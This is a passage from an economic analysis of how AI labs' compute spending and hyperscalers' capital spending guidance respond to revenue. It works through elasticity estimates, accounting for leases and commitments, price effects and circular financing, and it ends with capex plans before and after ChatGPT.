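The simplest way to relate the two series is the naive elasticity, which is the growth of log spending divided by the growth of log revenue over the same period, with no claim about cause:

naive elasticity = ln(later spending / earlier spending) / ln(later revenue / earlier revenue)

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent 4.3 times as much on compute as in the same months of 2025 and earned 13 times as much revenue. The natural logarithms of those ratios are 1.46 and 2.57, so the naive elasticity is 0.57. With changes this large, dividing the percentage increases instead (329 percent by 1,206 percent) would give a very different result, 0.27, which is not the slope on a logarithmic graph.

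The longest comparison for OpenAI uses computing capacity instead of spending. According to figures Friar published in January 2026, capacity grew 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025 and annualised revenue grew about tenfold, which gives a naive elasticity of 0.98. Dollar spending gives about the same elasticity for the following year. Brockman expected spending to triple from 2025 to 2026, while the company's revenue run rate rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, as You and Bye report.

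The next table adds several other periods for Anthropic.

| Comparison | Growth in compute | Growth in revenue | Naive elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to Q3 2026 at an annual rate | 91 times | 1,650 times | 0.61 |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2025 to first nine months of 2026 | 4.3 times | 13.1 times | 0.57 |
| Anthropic, Q1 to Q2 2026 | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 0.55 |
| Anthropic, Q2 to Q3 2026 | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 |
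| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 (capacity) | 9.5 times | 10 times | 0.98 |
| OpenAI, 2025 to 2026 (planned spending) | 3 times | 3.1 times | 0.98 |

Using these numbers as β in the earlier two-equation example, with γ at 0.8, would give a multiplier of 1.8 for Anthropic (β = 0.57) and 4.6 for OpenAI (β = 0.98). These multipliers would imply very different futures, even though the two labs are in the same business and bought similar chips in the same years.

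Much of the gap between the labs' naive elasticities comes from how much Anthropic spent at the start. A naive elasticity below one means that spending has fallen relative to revenue. In 2023 Anthropic spent more than ten dollars on compute for every dollar it earned, and investors funded the difference. A lab that starts out like this has to lower the ratio to cover its own costs, and while the ratio is falling, its naive elasticity will be below one however its managers respond to revenue. OpenAI's ratio has hardly changed. It spent roughly $1.28 on compute per dollar of revenue in 2025, and its 2026 plan is about $1.25 per dollar of its August run rate.

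Comparing the two labs with each other gives yet another value. Anthropic's revenue grew almost elevenfold a year between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's grew a little over threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Their compute spending grew at more similar rates, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A line through those two points has a slope of about 0.24. Two points are too few for a reliable estimate, but the low slope suggests that much of the growth in spending is common to both labs and has little to do with how well either one's products sell.

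### Why neither number is β

In the two-equation example, investment depends on revenue and on everything else: i = βr + u. Taking the change in each term over a period and dividing by the change in r gives

naive elasticity = β + (change in u) / (change in r)

So the naive elasticity equals β only if revenue alone changed investment. Over these years, investors also grew more confident, models improved, and chip supply expanded, all of which belong in u. The formula also leaves out compute's effect on revenue.

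The same data therefore fit any β, provided the other influences were the right size. The table gives the required size. A value of 2 means that these influences would have doubled compute if revenue had not changed.

| If β were | Other influences on Anthropic's spending, 2025 to 2026 | Other influences on OpenAI's capacity, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
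| 1 | 0.3 | 0.95 |

If β is one, something must have held Anthropic's spending to a third of the level its revenue would predict. Anthropic had the money to spend more. Financing brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Parekh, about twelve times the compute bill for those months. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) also concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. But slow construction and Amodei's cautious ordering could have kept spending well below the level Anthropic would have chosen with hindsight. A β of one over several years, with a much weaker response within one year, would produce this pattern.

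A β of zero is equally hard to rule out from these figures, since investors could have paid for the extra compute ahead of sales. They had the money to do so. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share offering in November raised $81.3 billion. That is more than twice its revenue for the twelve months to September. The investors' money counts towards β if they invested because of the revenue figures, and towards δ if they invested because of the models' abilities.

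### Recognised revenue and run rates

Both naive elasticities also depend on how revenue is measured. Anthropic's 0.57 is based on recognised revenue, which a company books under accounting rules for services it has already delivered. OpenAI's 0.98 is based on run-rate revenue, which was above $20 billion at the end of 2025, although the company recognised only $13.07 billion for the year.

When growth is steady, run rate and recognised revenue give the same elasticity, because the run rate stays a fixed percentage above recognised revenue and so grows at the same pace. The elasticities differ when growth speeds up or slows down. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's run rate more than tripled, according to You and Bye, while its recognised revenue rose 2.3-fold over the previous quarter. Customers who signed up in March had added only a few weeks of revenue to the quarter but counted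 in full towards the run rate. Whatever Anthropic spent on compute that quarter, its naive elasticity would be at least 23 percent lower with the run rate than with recognised revenue.

The labs also account for cloud sales differently. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only the share it receives as revenue, whereas Anthropic counts the full price, as You and Bye note. This inflates Anthropic's revenue compared with OpenAI's. It would also bias the elasticity if cloud sales grew faster than direct sales, since Anthropic's measured revenue would then grow faster than the money it keeps.

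### Dollars, gigawatts and chips

A weakness specific to the OpenAI comparison for 2023 to 2025 is that it measures compute in gigawatts, a unit of power, while β concerns investment in dollars. The result is also sensitive to rounding. Friar's figure of 0.2 gigawatts for 2023 could stand for anything from 0.15 to 0.25, and the naive elasticity is 1.10 at the low end of that range and 0.88 at the high end.

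Dollars, power and computing power also grow at different rates, because newer chips do more work per dollar and per watt. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, 2.5 to 3 times as much as a year earlier. Computing power, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, would grow roughly fourfold. If revenue triples, growth of 2.5 times gives a naive elasticity of 0.83, threefold growth gives 1.0 and fourfold growth gives 1.26, though all three are based on much the same build-out. A timeline model that converts dollars into computing power in a separate step needs the elasticity in dollars, and using 1.26 would count the improvement in chips twice.

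OpenAI's dollar figures for earlier years are rougher, but they suggest a lower elasticity. Its compute spending rose about 2.4-fold from 2024 to 2025. If it had also risen 2.4-fold the year before, the naive elasticity for 2023 to 2025 would be about 0.75 instead of 0.98.

Capacity is slow to change, too. OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts, so they stay in its fleet for years, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains. Its capacity in 2025 therefore reflects decisions from several earlier years, when the company knew much less about its revenue. Anthropic's compute bill also reflects earlier decisions, but to a lesser extent. One possible adjustment is to compare compute growth with revenue growth a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue rose 11.9-fold from 2024 to 2025, and comparing the 4.3-fold rise in compute with that gives 0.59, almost the same as before. Because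 revenue grew at such an even pace, the result hardly depends on the delay and cannot be used to estimate how long the delay is.

### Compute for research and compute for customers

Part of any lab's compute spending goes to serving customers. This part rises almost automatically with sales, because most customers pay for what they use. Consumption-based charges brought in 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. If customers use twice as much and the models are no cheaper to run, the company needs about twice as much compute to serve them. By contrast, a lab can choose whether to expand its research compute, the part that leads to better models.

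It is difficult to separate compute spending on research from compute spending on serving customers. The split Kahn reported for Anthropic's first half of 2026, with $2.4 billion for serving customers, adds up to $12.1 billion, but the company spent only $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in total. The research figure probably includes other costs such as salaries, so research took a smaller share of Anthropic's compute than the split suggests. Epoch AI also could not separate Anthropic's staff costs in its own breakdown of AI companies' spending.

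If the $2.4 billion figure is right, serving customers accounted for about 27 percent of compute spending. OpenAI's share in 2024 was similar, at $2 billion out of $7 billion. If the share was also 27 percent for Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026, and its spending on compute for customers had grown in proportion to revenue since 2025, then the rest of its compute spending grew 3.4-fold. The naive elasticity for the rest would be 0.48. If serving customers accounted for half of the spending instead, the elasticity would be 0.37.

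These figures are only as accurate as the assumed split, and better models or chips can cut the cost of serving a customer. Still, 0.57 seems too high for a forecaster who wants to know how research compute has moved with revenue. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate their compute. With a few years of such figures, forecasters could calculate the research part directly.

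### Dearer compute at short notice

Anthropic's naive elasticity of 1.5 between the second and third quarters of 2026 stands out. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), while the compute bill grew by 78 percent, faster than in the previous quarter. Anthropic attributes the rise in its compute bill to $5.0 billion of third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts.

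Higher prices therefore account for some of the jump in spending. The company did not publish the size of the premium. These estimates assume, for simplicity, that none of the second quarter's compute was short-term. If short-term compute cost 50 percent more than usual, the third-quarter bill at normal prices would have been $8.2 billion and the naive elasticity 1.0. If it cost twice as much as usual, those figures would have been $7.4 billion and 0.7. Over the full nine months the correction is small, and a doubled price would lower the elasticity only from 0.57 to 0.51.

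Nolan reports that price reductions and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, the naive elasticity of 1.5 would have been about 1.4.

These purchases may still be the best evidence in the accounts that spending responds to revenue. A lab cannot get a new data centre in two months, but it can rent chips for a few months if demand exceeds its plans. Short-term compute made up half of Anthropic's third-quarter bill, right after a quarter in which revenue more than doubled. Anthropic may have paid extra to catch up with customer demand, or it may have wanted more compute for research and had just raised the money for it. The published totals are consistent with either explanation.

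### What purchase commitments record

Anthropic's largest figures are its purchase commitments, which totaled $895.4 billion in the amendment of 2 November, slightly below the figure given earlier, which dates from later that month. MarketWatch reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and a total of $447.5 billion before 2031. The remaining payments run until 2045. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

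The total is about 25 times Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, so current sales can hardly explain it. Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had yet to recognise at the end of September, according to Sacra, so it had committed to spend $65 for each dollar its customers had committed to pay. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its revenue is not under long-term contract (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*). The commitments reflect both what Anthropic expects to sell and what its suppliers were willing to offer, including Google, which is also an Anthropic investor.

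Compute commitments also change in ways that would distort any quarterly comparison with revenue. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between filings one week apart, according to Rijo. The October prospectus gave no overall total, and outside tallies differed widely. Forlini's (2026) article was titled *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, while Parekh counted about $800 billion.

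The payment schedule is more useful than the total because it shows when payments are due. Anthropic spent between $20.9 billion and $22.2 billion on compute in the year to September 2026, depending on the figure used for the missing quarter. If it records the $69.8 billion due over the next year as compute spending in that year, its spending will more than triple even without new contracts. It may record some of the payments later, particularly those for equipment it leases or owns, because it spreads the cost of that equipment over several years.

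These obligations make it easier for Anthropic to raise compute spending than to cut it in the short run. It can add short-term compute within months of an unexpectedly good year, though at a high price, but after a bad year it would still owe nearly all of the $69.8 billion unless its suppliers agreed to renegotiate. Revenue has risen in every quarter of the published accounts, so any elasticity calculated from them describes only the response to rising revenue.

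## What capital spending guidance measures

The labs' accounts show only past spending. The hyperscalers, which own much of the computing power the labs rent, also publish how much capital spending they expect next, known as capex guidance. Executives usually give this guidance on the earnings call, where they discuss each quarter's results with analysts, and can revise it on the next call three months later.

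Alphabet, Google's parent company, gives a range for capital spending in the calendar year, and Amazon gives an approximate total. Microsoft often gives only a minimum for the next quarter, such as "over $50 billion". By October 2026 the companies had described their plans for 2027 only in words. For instance, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026), a quarterly tally of hyperscaler spending, records that Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more". Guidance is not binding, and both Amazon and Microsoft warn on their calls that results may differ materially.

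Forecasters like guidance because each revision is public, dated and forward-looking, so they can compare it with the news that came just before. In July 2026, for example, Alphabet raised the midpoint of its guidance for the year from $185 billion to $200 billion, or 8 percent. It also reported quarterly cloud revenue 10 percent above analysts' expectations (S&P Global, 2026). Dividing the log change in guidance by the log revenue surprise gives an elasticity of about 0.8, which looks like a reasonable first estimate of β.

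In October, Microsoft reported revenue at Azure, its cloud business, that was 2.6 percent above forecasts, and it lowered its capex guidance by 2.9 percent. The same calculation now gives a very different elasticity of −1.1, which would mean that Microsoft invests less when it sells more. This estimate is misleading because the cut had nothing to do with sales.

### What counts as capex

A company can buy a data centre or lease one. If a lease covers most of the building's useful life, accountants treat it much like a purchase paid for in instalments and call it a finance lease. Microsoft adds the full value of a finance lease to its capex on the day the lease starts. A shorter lease is usually an operating lease, which is closer to ordinary rent and is not included in capex. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft reported capex of $45.2 billion, including $7.4 billion of finance leases,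 and paid $39.4 billion in cash for property and equipment. The finance leases and cash payments add up to $46.8 billion, which is more than the reported capex, probably because Microsoft pays some bills in a different quarter from the delivery.

The dividing line between the two kinds of lease can change guidance by billions of dollars. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) extended the estimated life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60 percent of a 25-year one, so more of its future leases will count as operating leases. For this reason alone, Microsoft lowered its expected capex for 2026 from about $190 billion to about $175 billion, without changing its investment plans.

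Amazon's guidance is for cash capex, whereas Fitzgerald's totals for the company include finance leases. His figures imply that Amazon spent about $180 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting that from its guidance of $220 billion leaves $40 billion for the fourth quarter, about half of what it spent in the third. At least part of this apparent drop comes from mixing the two measures.

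Fiscal years cause a similar problem, because Microsoft's runs from July to June. The combined capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was 84 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. At that pace, a total for the year to June would be about a quarter lower than one for the calendar year. Microsoft now also gives a calendar-year figure, which makes comparison easier.

Capex also pays for things other than AI. When Amazon first guided to about $200 billion for 2026, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, named robotics and satellites alongside AI and chips. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, received $51.1 billion in the third quarter, between two-thirds and three-quarters of Amazon's capex, depending on the measure. AWS itself earns most of its revenue from services other than AI. Its AI revenue had a run rate of just over $25 billion in July, out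 of $169 billion for the division, according to StatementDog's call transcript, *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

Amazon expected to spend $125 billion in 2025 (CRN, *Amazon Q3 Results*), and its guidance for 2026 is $220 billion, 76 percent more. Revenue at AWS was growing by 37 percent a year in mid-2026, which gives a naive elasticity of 1.8. AI revenue at AWS had at least doubled in a year, and using that instead gives at most 0.8. The choice of revenue figure can therefore more than double an estimate. A proper estimate would also need the share of the $220 billion that Amazon spends on AI, which it does not publish.

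Rented capacity is harder still to track. Alphabet planned to lease data centre capacity from other companies in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rivkin's *Alphabet Inc (GOOG:NASDAQ)*. Meta owns 20 percent of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total, and will start leasing the sites in 2028 and 2029. Its partners are paying the other $33 billion or so, which does not appear in Meta's capex during construction. Google had signed purchase commitments of $924 billion by the end of September, more than four times its capex guidance for the year.

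### First guidance and actual spending

Alphabet first expected to spend $75 billion in 2025 and raised that to $85 billion in July, as PYMNTS's *Pichai* reports. It spent $91.4 billion, according to *Alphabet Forecasts 97% CapEx Surge to $175–185B for AI Buildout, Shares Fall*. That was 22 percent above the first guidance and 8 percent above the July guidance.

The table compares this with other periods. For 2026, it uses October guidance instead of actual spending. For Amazon in 2025, it shows a late revision reported in Outlook Business' *Amazon Beats Street View in Q3 Earnings*. Percentages for ranges are based on their midpoints.

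| Company and period | Earlier guidance | Actual spending or latest guidance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | $75 billion | $91.4 billion (actual) | +22% |
| Amazon, 2025 | $118 billion | $125 billion (October 2025) | +6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | +11% |
| Amazon, 2026 | $200 billion | $220 billion | +10% |
| Meta, 2026 | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | +12% |
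| Microsoft, 2026 | $190 billion (April) | $170 billion | −11% |
| Microsoft, quarter to September 2025 | $30 billion | $34.9 billion (actual) | +16% |
| Microsoft, quarter to June 2026 | over $40 billion | $41 billion (actual) | up to +3% |
| Microsoft, quarter to September 2026 | over $50 billion | $45.2 billion (actual) | at least −10% |

Guidance for a given year typically moved by about 10 percent, usually upwards. If companies set their first guidance cautiously, some of each increase was predictable in January and doesn't reflect later news about revenue. A forecaster could in principle subtract the usual upward drift, but six company-years from a single boom are too few to estimate it. No larger sample is available. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the surge in technology capex involved fewer than half a dozen of the 510 companies studied.

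The drift may not continue in 2026. To reach its guidance, Alphabet would have to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, 23 to 42 percent more than in its record third quarter. Meta would have to increase its quarterly spending by 41 to 70 percent. If equipment arrives late, both will probably fall short.

Ranges also narrow as the year goes on. In October, Meta raised the bottom of its range from $130 billion to $135 billion and left the top at $145 billion. The midpoint rose by $2.5 billion, but Meta already knew its spending for nine months of the year and may have ruled out the lowest outcomes without planning to spend more.

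Despite its errors, first guidance often contains more news than any later revision. Alphabet's initial range for 2026 was about 50 percent above earlier forecasts of roughly $120 billion. Microsoft's April guidance was $190 billion, while analysts had expected $154.6 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A study that used only revisions to a company's own guidance would miss both surprises.

### The revisions of 2026

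Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined guidance for 2026 at more than $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. The January total includes his own estimate of $140 billion for Microsoft. Measured at midpoints, the total rose by about $85 billion, from $645 billion to $730 billion. The next table breaks down that increase by the reason each company gave.

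| Month | Company | Change in midpoint | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Alphabet | +$5 billion | Acquisition of Intersect, a developer of energy and data centre projects |
| April | Microsoft | +$50 billion, compared with Fitzgerald's estimate | About $25 billion from dearer components; no breakdown of the rest |
| July | Alphabet | +$15 billion | Faster delivery of capacity to meet demand |
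| July | Amazon | +$20 billion | Dearer memory |
| July | Microsoft | −$15 billion | Reclassified leases |
| By July | Meta | +$12.5 billion | None in Fitzgerald's account |
| October | Meta | +$2.5 billion | None in Fitzgerald's account |
| October | Microsoft | −$5 billion | Late deliveries of outside capacity |

Higher equipment prices account for about $45 billion, or more than half of the net increase. Alphabet's $15 billion revision in July is the only one that a company explicitly attributed to demand, and faster delivery was as much a part of the reason reported in W.Media's *AI infrastructure demand pushes Alphabet’s 2026 capex guidance to US$ 205 billion* (2026). Demand may also explain Meta's $15 billion and the other $25 billion at Microsoft, but the Microsoft figure partly reflects the gap between an outsider's estimate and the company's plans.

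Fitzgerald's comparison also leaves out the April round, when Microsoft's figure rose before falling in July. The figure is $35 billion higher in his July column than in his January column. Attributing that rise to Microsoft's strong July results would be a mistake, because the increase came in April and the only July revision was the accounting cut.

In October, Microsoft lowered its capital spending guidance for the year to about $170 billion because other companies had not delivered capacity due in the third quarter. The delay left its spending at least 10 percent below what it had guided. Microsoft expects the missing capacity in the first half of 2027. Around the same time, IREN, a specialist AI cloud company, pushed its target of more than $4 billion in annualised revenue back into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity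 Deliveries* (2026).

Demand was strong throughout. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Azure's quarterly revenue grew by 48 percent to $33.17 billion. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Sales beat forecasts because engineers got more work out of existing chips and customers paid more for AI output than Microsoft had expected. The negative elasticity calculated earlier therefore shows only that Microsoft could not spend additional revenue on equipment that had not arrived.

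Supply limits also make causation run backwards, from investment to revenue. This effect is γ, not β. In July, Microsoft attributed part of Azure's growth to new capacity that it had brought online early and sold quickly. Gerut (2026) reports in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* that Jassy likewise gave added capacity as one cause of faster growth at AWS.

Even without shortages, guidance for a single year could capture only part of the response. Jassy told analysts that Amazon starts spending on a data centre two years before it can install servers there, but buys the servers only a few months before using them, and doesn't buy them if the demand is not there. At Alphabet, servers and networking equipment made up about 65 percent of spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If only this part can react within a year, and it rises in proportion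 to revenue, a 10 percent rise in revenue would raise total spending by 6.5 percent. The estimated β would then be 0.65, even if β were one over a longer period.

### Coding agents and cloud demand

Executives on these calls mention coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, mainly as evidence of demand. When Microsoft announced its $190 billion in April, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that customers were already paying for coding tools by usage, possibly at scale. Hood added that use of Microsoft's Copilot assistants, including those for coding, had been on a different trajectory that quarter. In July, Jassy mentioned Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Amazon's own Kiro, whose usage had tripled in three months.

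Cloud demand more broadly was also strong. Alphabet reported in its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that cloud revenue had grown by 63 percent and that its backlog, the value of signed contracts it had yet to fulfil, had nearly doubled in a quarter to $462 billion. Executives described internal and external demand for AI computing as unprecedented. But Alphabet attributed that month's increase in guidance to an acquisition, and Amazon attributed its July increase to memory prices. None of the three companies quantified how much coding agents had added to its guidance.

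Demand may have mattered indirectly. When memory became more expensive, Amazon could have kept to its $200 billion and bought fewer servers. It chose to pay more, and Jassy still expected to run short of capacity in 2026 and 2027. A company with weak sales would have been more likely to cut its order. The extra $20 billion is therefore some evidence that demand was strong, but poor evidence of how much more Amazon would invest if revenue rose.

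### How a price rise can look like a response to revenue

Spending is price multiplied by quantity, so in logarithms the growth of spending is the growth of prices plus the growth of quantities. Dividing by the growth of revenue gives

naive elasticity in dollars = naive elasticity in quantities + (growth of log prices) / (growth of log revenue)

The last term can be large. SiliconANGLE reports that Microsoft's planned $190 billion would be 61 percent more than it spent in 2025, which implies about $118 billion for that year. Azure's revenue was growing by 40 percent a year. Dividing the logarithm of 1.61 by that of 1.40 gives a naive elasticity of 1.4. Without the $25 billion added by higher component prices, Microsoft would have planned to spend $165 billion, or 40 percent more than in 2025, and the elasticity would have been 1.0. In this example, a 15 percent rise in prices adds 0.4 to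 the apparent response without adding any equipment.

Whether to remove the price effect depends on the question. Microsoft has limited influence over the price of memory, so for Microsoft the increase belongs in u, the other influences on investment in the two-equation example. For the industry as a whole, AI companies' own demand may have pushed prices up. If so, part of the increase is an effect of AI revenue and belongs in a β measured in dollars. In either case, a timeline forecaster needs the quantity purchased.

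The same ambiguity affects forecasts for 2027. In October 2026, the market research firm TrendForce expected nine large cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that TrendForce raised its forecast of growth in 2027 from 50 to 60 percent. The revision adds about $96 billion to forecast spending in 2027. If equipment cost 6.7 percent more than TrendForce had previously assumed, spending would rise by that amount without any additional servers. Prepayments can also mislead, because a company that pays early to secure scarce equipment moves spending forward without necessarily buying more in total.

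### Money that circulates

Some cloud companies invest in the labs that rent their capacity. Amazon holds a stake in Anthropic, which has made a multi-year commitment to use Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, which rents capacity from Microsoft and, according to Amazon, has also committed to about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity.

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab. The lab uses the money to rent computing power, and the cloud company spends $10 billion on chips to supply it. Adding the lab's funding, its compute spending and the cloud company's capex gives $30 billion of AI investment, but the chips cost only $10 billion. The total is just as misleading if a chipmaker funds the lab, and the chipmaker also gets the money back through chip sales.

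Circulating money also distorts β. The cloud company in the example eventually records $10 billion of AI revenue, even if nobody outside the arrangement has paid for an AI product. Its revenue and capex rise together, so a researcher might conclude that the revenue caused the capex, although the decision to back the lab caused both. Researchers can avoid this error by counting equipment once, at the company that buys it, and counting as AI revenue only what users outside the arrangement pay.

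Frontier AI labs distort Microsoft's figures for future contracts much more than its figures for current sales. Its backlog of commercial contracts grew by 84 percent in the year to June 2026, to $678 billion, but by only 25 percent without OpenAI. Those growth rates imply that OpenAI accounted for at least $217 billion, or about a third of the backlog. But nearly 90 percent of Microsoft's cloud revenue for the year came from customers other than frontier AI labs. A forecaster who uses current revenue to explain capex therefore has less to correct for than one who uses the backlog.

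Profits are a worse guide than either. Amazon's net income of $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, which Gerut attributes mainly to its investments in Anthropic. A gain on a stake is not revenue from AI, and it may reflect investors' hopes for Anthropic, which is also a major customer of Amazon's data centres.

Chip sales create the opposite problem, because a total that includes only hyperscalers' capex can miss the chips they sell to others. Alphabet has agreed to sell TPUs, its own AI chips, to a select group of customers for use in their own data centres, and it sees demand from some frontier labs. It holds these chips as inventory until it ships them, so they never enter its capex.

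## Spending plans after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A forecaster could treat the release as a natural experiment and compare the capex plans that companies announced before and after it, but the result depends heavily on when the comparison ends. Three months after the release, Meta had cut its plans and Microsoft had raised its spending only a little. Two years after it, Microsoft was spending more than three times as much per quarter.

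### The plans by date

Meta gave a dollar range for each year's spending. Alphabet described only the direction of its spending in this period, and Microsoft rarely discussed spending beyond the next quarter.

| Date | Company | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Microsoft | Higher spending next quarter, after $6.6 billion in the quarter to September |
| October 2022 | Amazon | About $60 billion for 2022 |
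| 26 October 2022 | Meta | $34–39 billion for 2023 |
| 9 November 2022 | Meta | $34–37 billion for 2023 |
| **30 November 2022** | **OpenAI** | **Release of ChatGPT** |
| January 2023 | Microsoft | Higher spending next quarter |
| February 2023 | Meta | $30–33 billion for 2023 |
| February 2023 | Alphabet | 2023 about level with 2022 |
| April 2023 | Microsoft | A "material" increase next quarter, for AI infrastructure |
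| April 2023 | Amazon | Less in 2023 than the $59 billion of 2022 |
| July 2023 | Microsoft | An increase in every quarter to June 2024 |
| July 2023 | Meta | $27–30 billion for 2023 |
| August 2023 | Amazon | Slightly more than $50 billion for 2023 |
| October 2023 | Meta | $27–29 billion for 2023, $30–35 billion for 2024 |
| January 2024 | Alphabet | Notably more in 2024 than in 2023 |
| February 2024 | Meta | $30–37 billion for 2024 |
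| April 2024 | Meta | $35–40 billion for 2024 |
| April 2024 | Microsoft | More in the year to June 2025 than in the year before |
| July 2024 | Meta | $37–40 billion for 2024 |
| October 2024 | Meta | $38–40 billion for 2024 |
| October 2024 | Amazon | About $75 billion for 2024 |

Meta was already expanding its AI capacity before ChatGPT. In its October 2022 results, Meta (2022) attributed substantially all of its planned capex growth for 2023 to AI. It was also short of spare cash. Revenue had fallen by 4 percent in a year, and quarterly free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) had dropped from $9.5 billion to $173 million. Meta made its first cut on 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT's release.

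Meta made a larger cut in February 2023. According to Converge Digest's *Meta trims 2023 data center construction plans*, the company was switching to a cheaper data centre design that could hold both AI and other equipment. CNN (2023) reported that Meta's shares rose nearly 20 percent in after-hours trading, although the company had also announced better sales than analysts expected and a larger share buyback. When Meta lowered its spending range again in July, it cited savings on non-AI servers and delays that pushed some spending into 2024. A forecaster who treated these cuts as Meta's response to ChatGPT would conclude that an AI breakthrough reduces investment.

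### Microsoft's early increase

Microsoft was the first of the four to raise spending sharply. The table combines figures from its quarterly earnings calls. The last column shows how many percentage points AI services added to Azure's annual revenue growth.

| Quarter ending | Capex with finance leases | Cash paid for property and equipment | AI's contribution to Azure growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | $6.6 billion | $6.3 billion | not given |
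| December 2022 | $6.8 billion | $6.3 billion | not given |
| March 2023 | $7.8 billion | $6.6 billion | not given |
| June 2023 | $10.7 billion | $8.9 billion | about 1 point |
| September 2023 | $11.2 billion | $9.9 billion | about 3 points |
| December 2023 | $11.5 billion | $9.7 billion | 6 points |
| March 2024 | $14.0 billion | $11.0 billion | 7 points |
| June 2024 | $19.0 billion | $13.9 billion | 8 points |
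| September 2024 | $20.0 billion | $14.9 billion | about 12 points |
| December 2024 | $22.6 billion | $15.8 billion | 13 points |

The apparent jump from 8 to 12 points in 2024 comes mostly from a change in what Microsoft counts as Azure. In October, Microsoft described the 12 points as similar to the previous quarter.

Current sales cannot explain the increase in Microsoft's capex in early 2023. Between the quarters to September 2022 and June 2023, capex rose by 62 percent while Azure's annual growth slowed from 35 to 26 percent. On the April 2023 earnings call, Microsoft (2023) forecast that AI would add only about one percentage point to Azure's growth in the next quarter. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected revenue from the new infrastructure to grow over time. The increase looks more like δ, the direct response of investment to capability, than β, the response to revenue.

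Only part of the new money went on AI. When an analyst asked in July what was behind the increase, Hood listed data centres, ordinary processors, AI chips and networking equipment. She added that Microsoft had been slow to add even normal Azure capacity over the previous year. Part of the rise was therefore catching up and would probably have happened without ChatGPT.

### Nvidia's forecast and the money that moved

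A much clearer sign came on 24 May 2023, when Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, forecast revenue of about $11 billion for the quarter to July. That was 53 percent more than the $7.2 billion it had just reported. Analysts had expected revenue to stay at about $7.2 billion. Nvidia attributed the increase to demand for data centre chips to run generative AI. Its actual revenue for the quarter was $13.5 billion.

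Outside Microsoft, total capex did not rise comparably. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent about $122 billion between them in 2022. Their 2023 total comes to about $110 billion, a tenth less, based on Amazon's August plan, the midpoint of Meta's October range and the $32.3 billion that Alphabet actually spent. Nvidia's sales could have risen without these three buying more, because it also sold to AI labs, smaller cloud companies and many other buyers. But the three could also have bought more AI chips while spending less overall, by cutting other spending.

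Amazon did cut other spending. Retail Dive reported that lower investment in its delivery network would account for most of the fall in its 2023 capex. On its August call, as quoted by CapEdge, Amazon said it expected higher spending on AWS, including for generative AI, to offset part of the fall. Alphabet likewise planned to spend more on technical infrastructure and less on offices, with total capex roughly unchanged.

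The hidden response can be large. Suppose a company spends $50 billion a year, including $10 billion on AI equipment. It then doubles its AI spending each year, while its other spending falls by a quarter and then stays flat.

| Year | AI equipment | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $40 billion | $50 billion |
| 2 | $20 billion | $30 billion | $50 billion |
| 3 | $40 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion |

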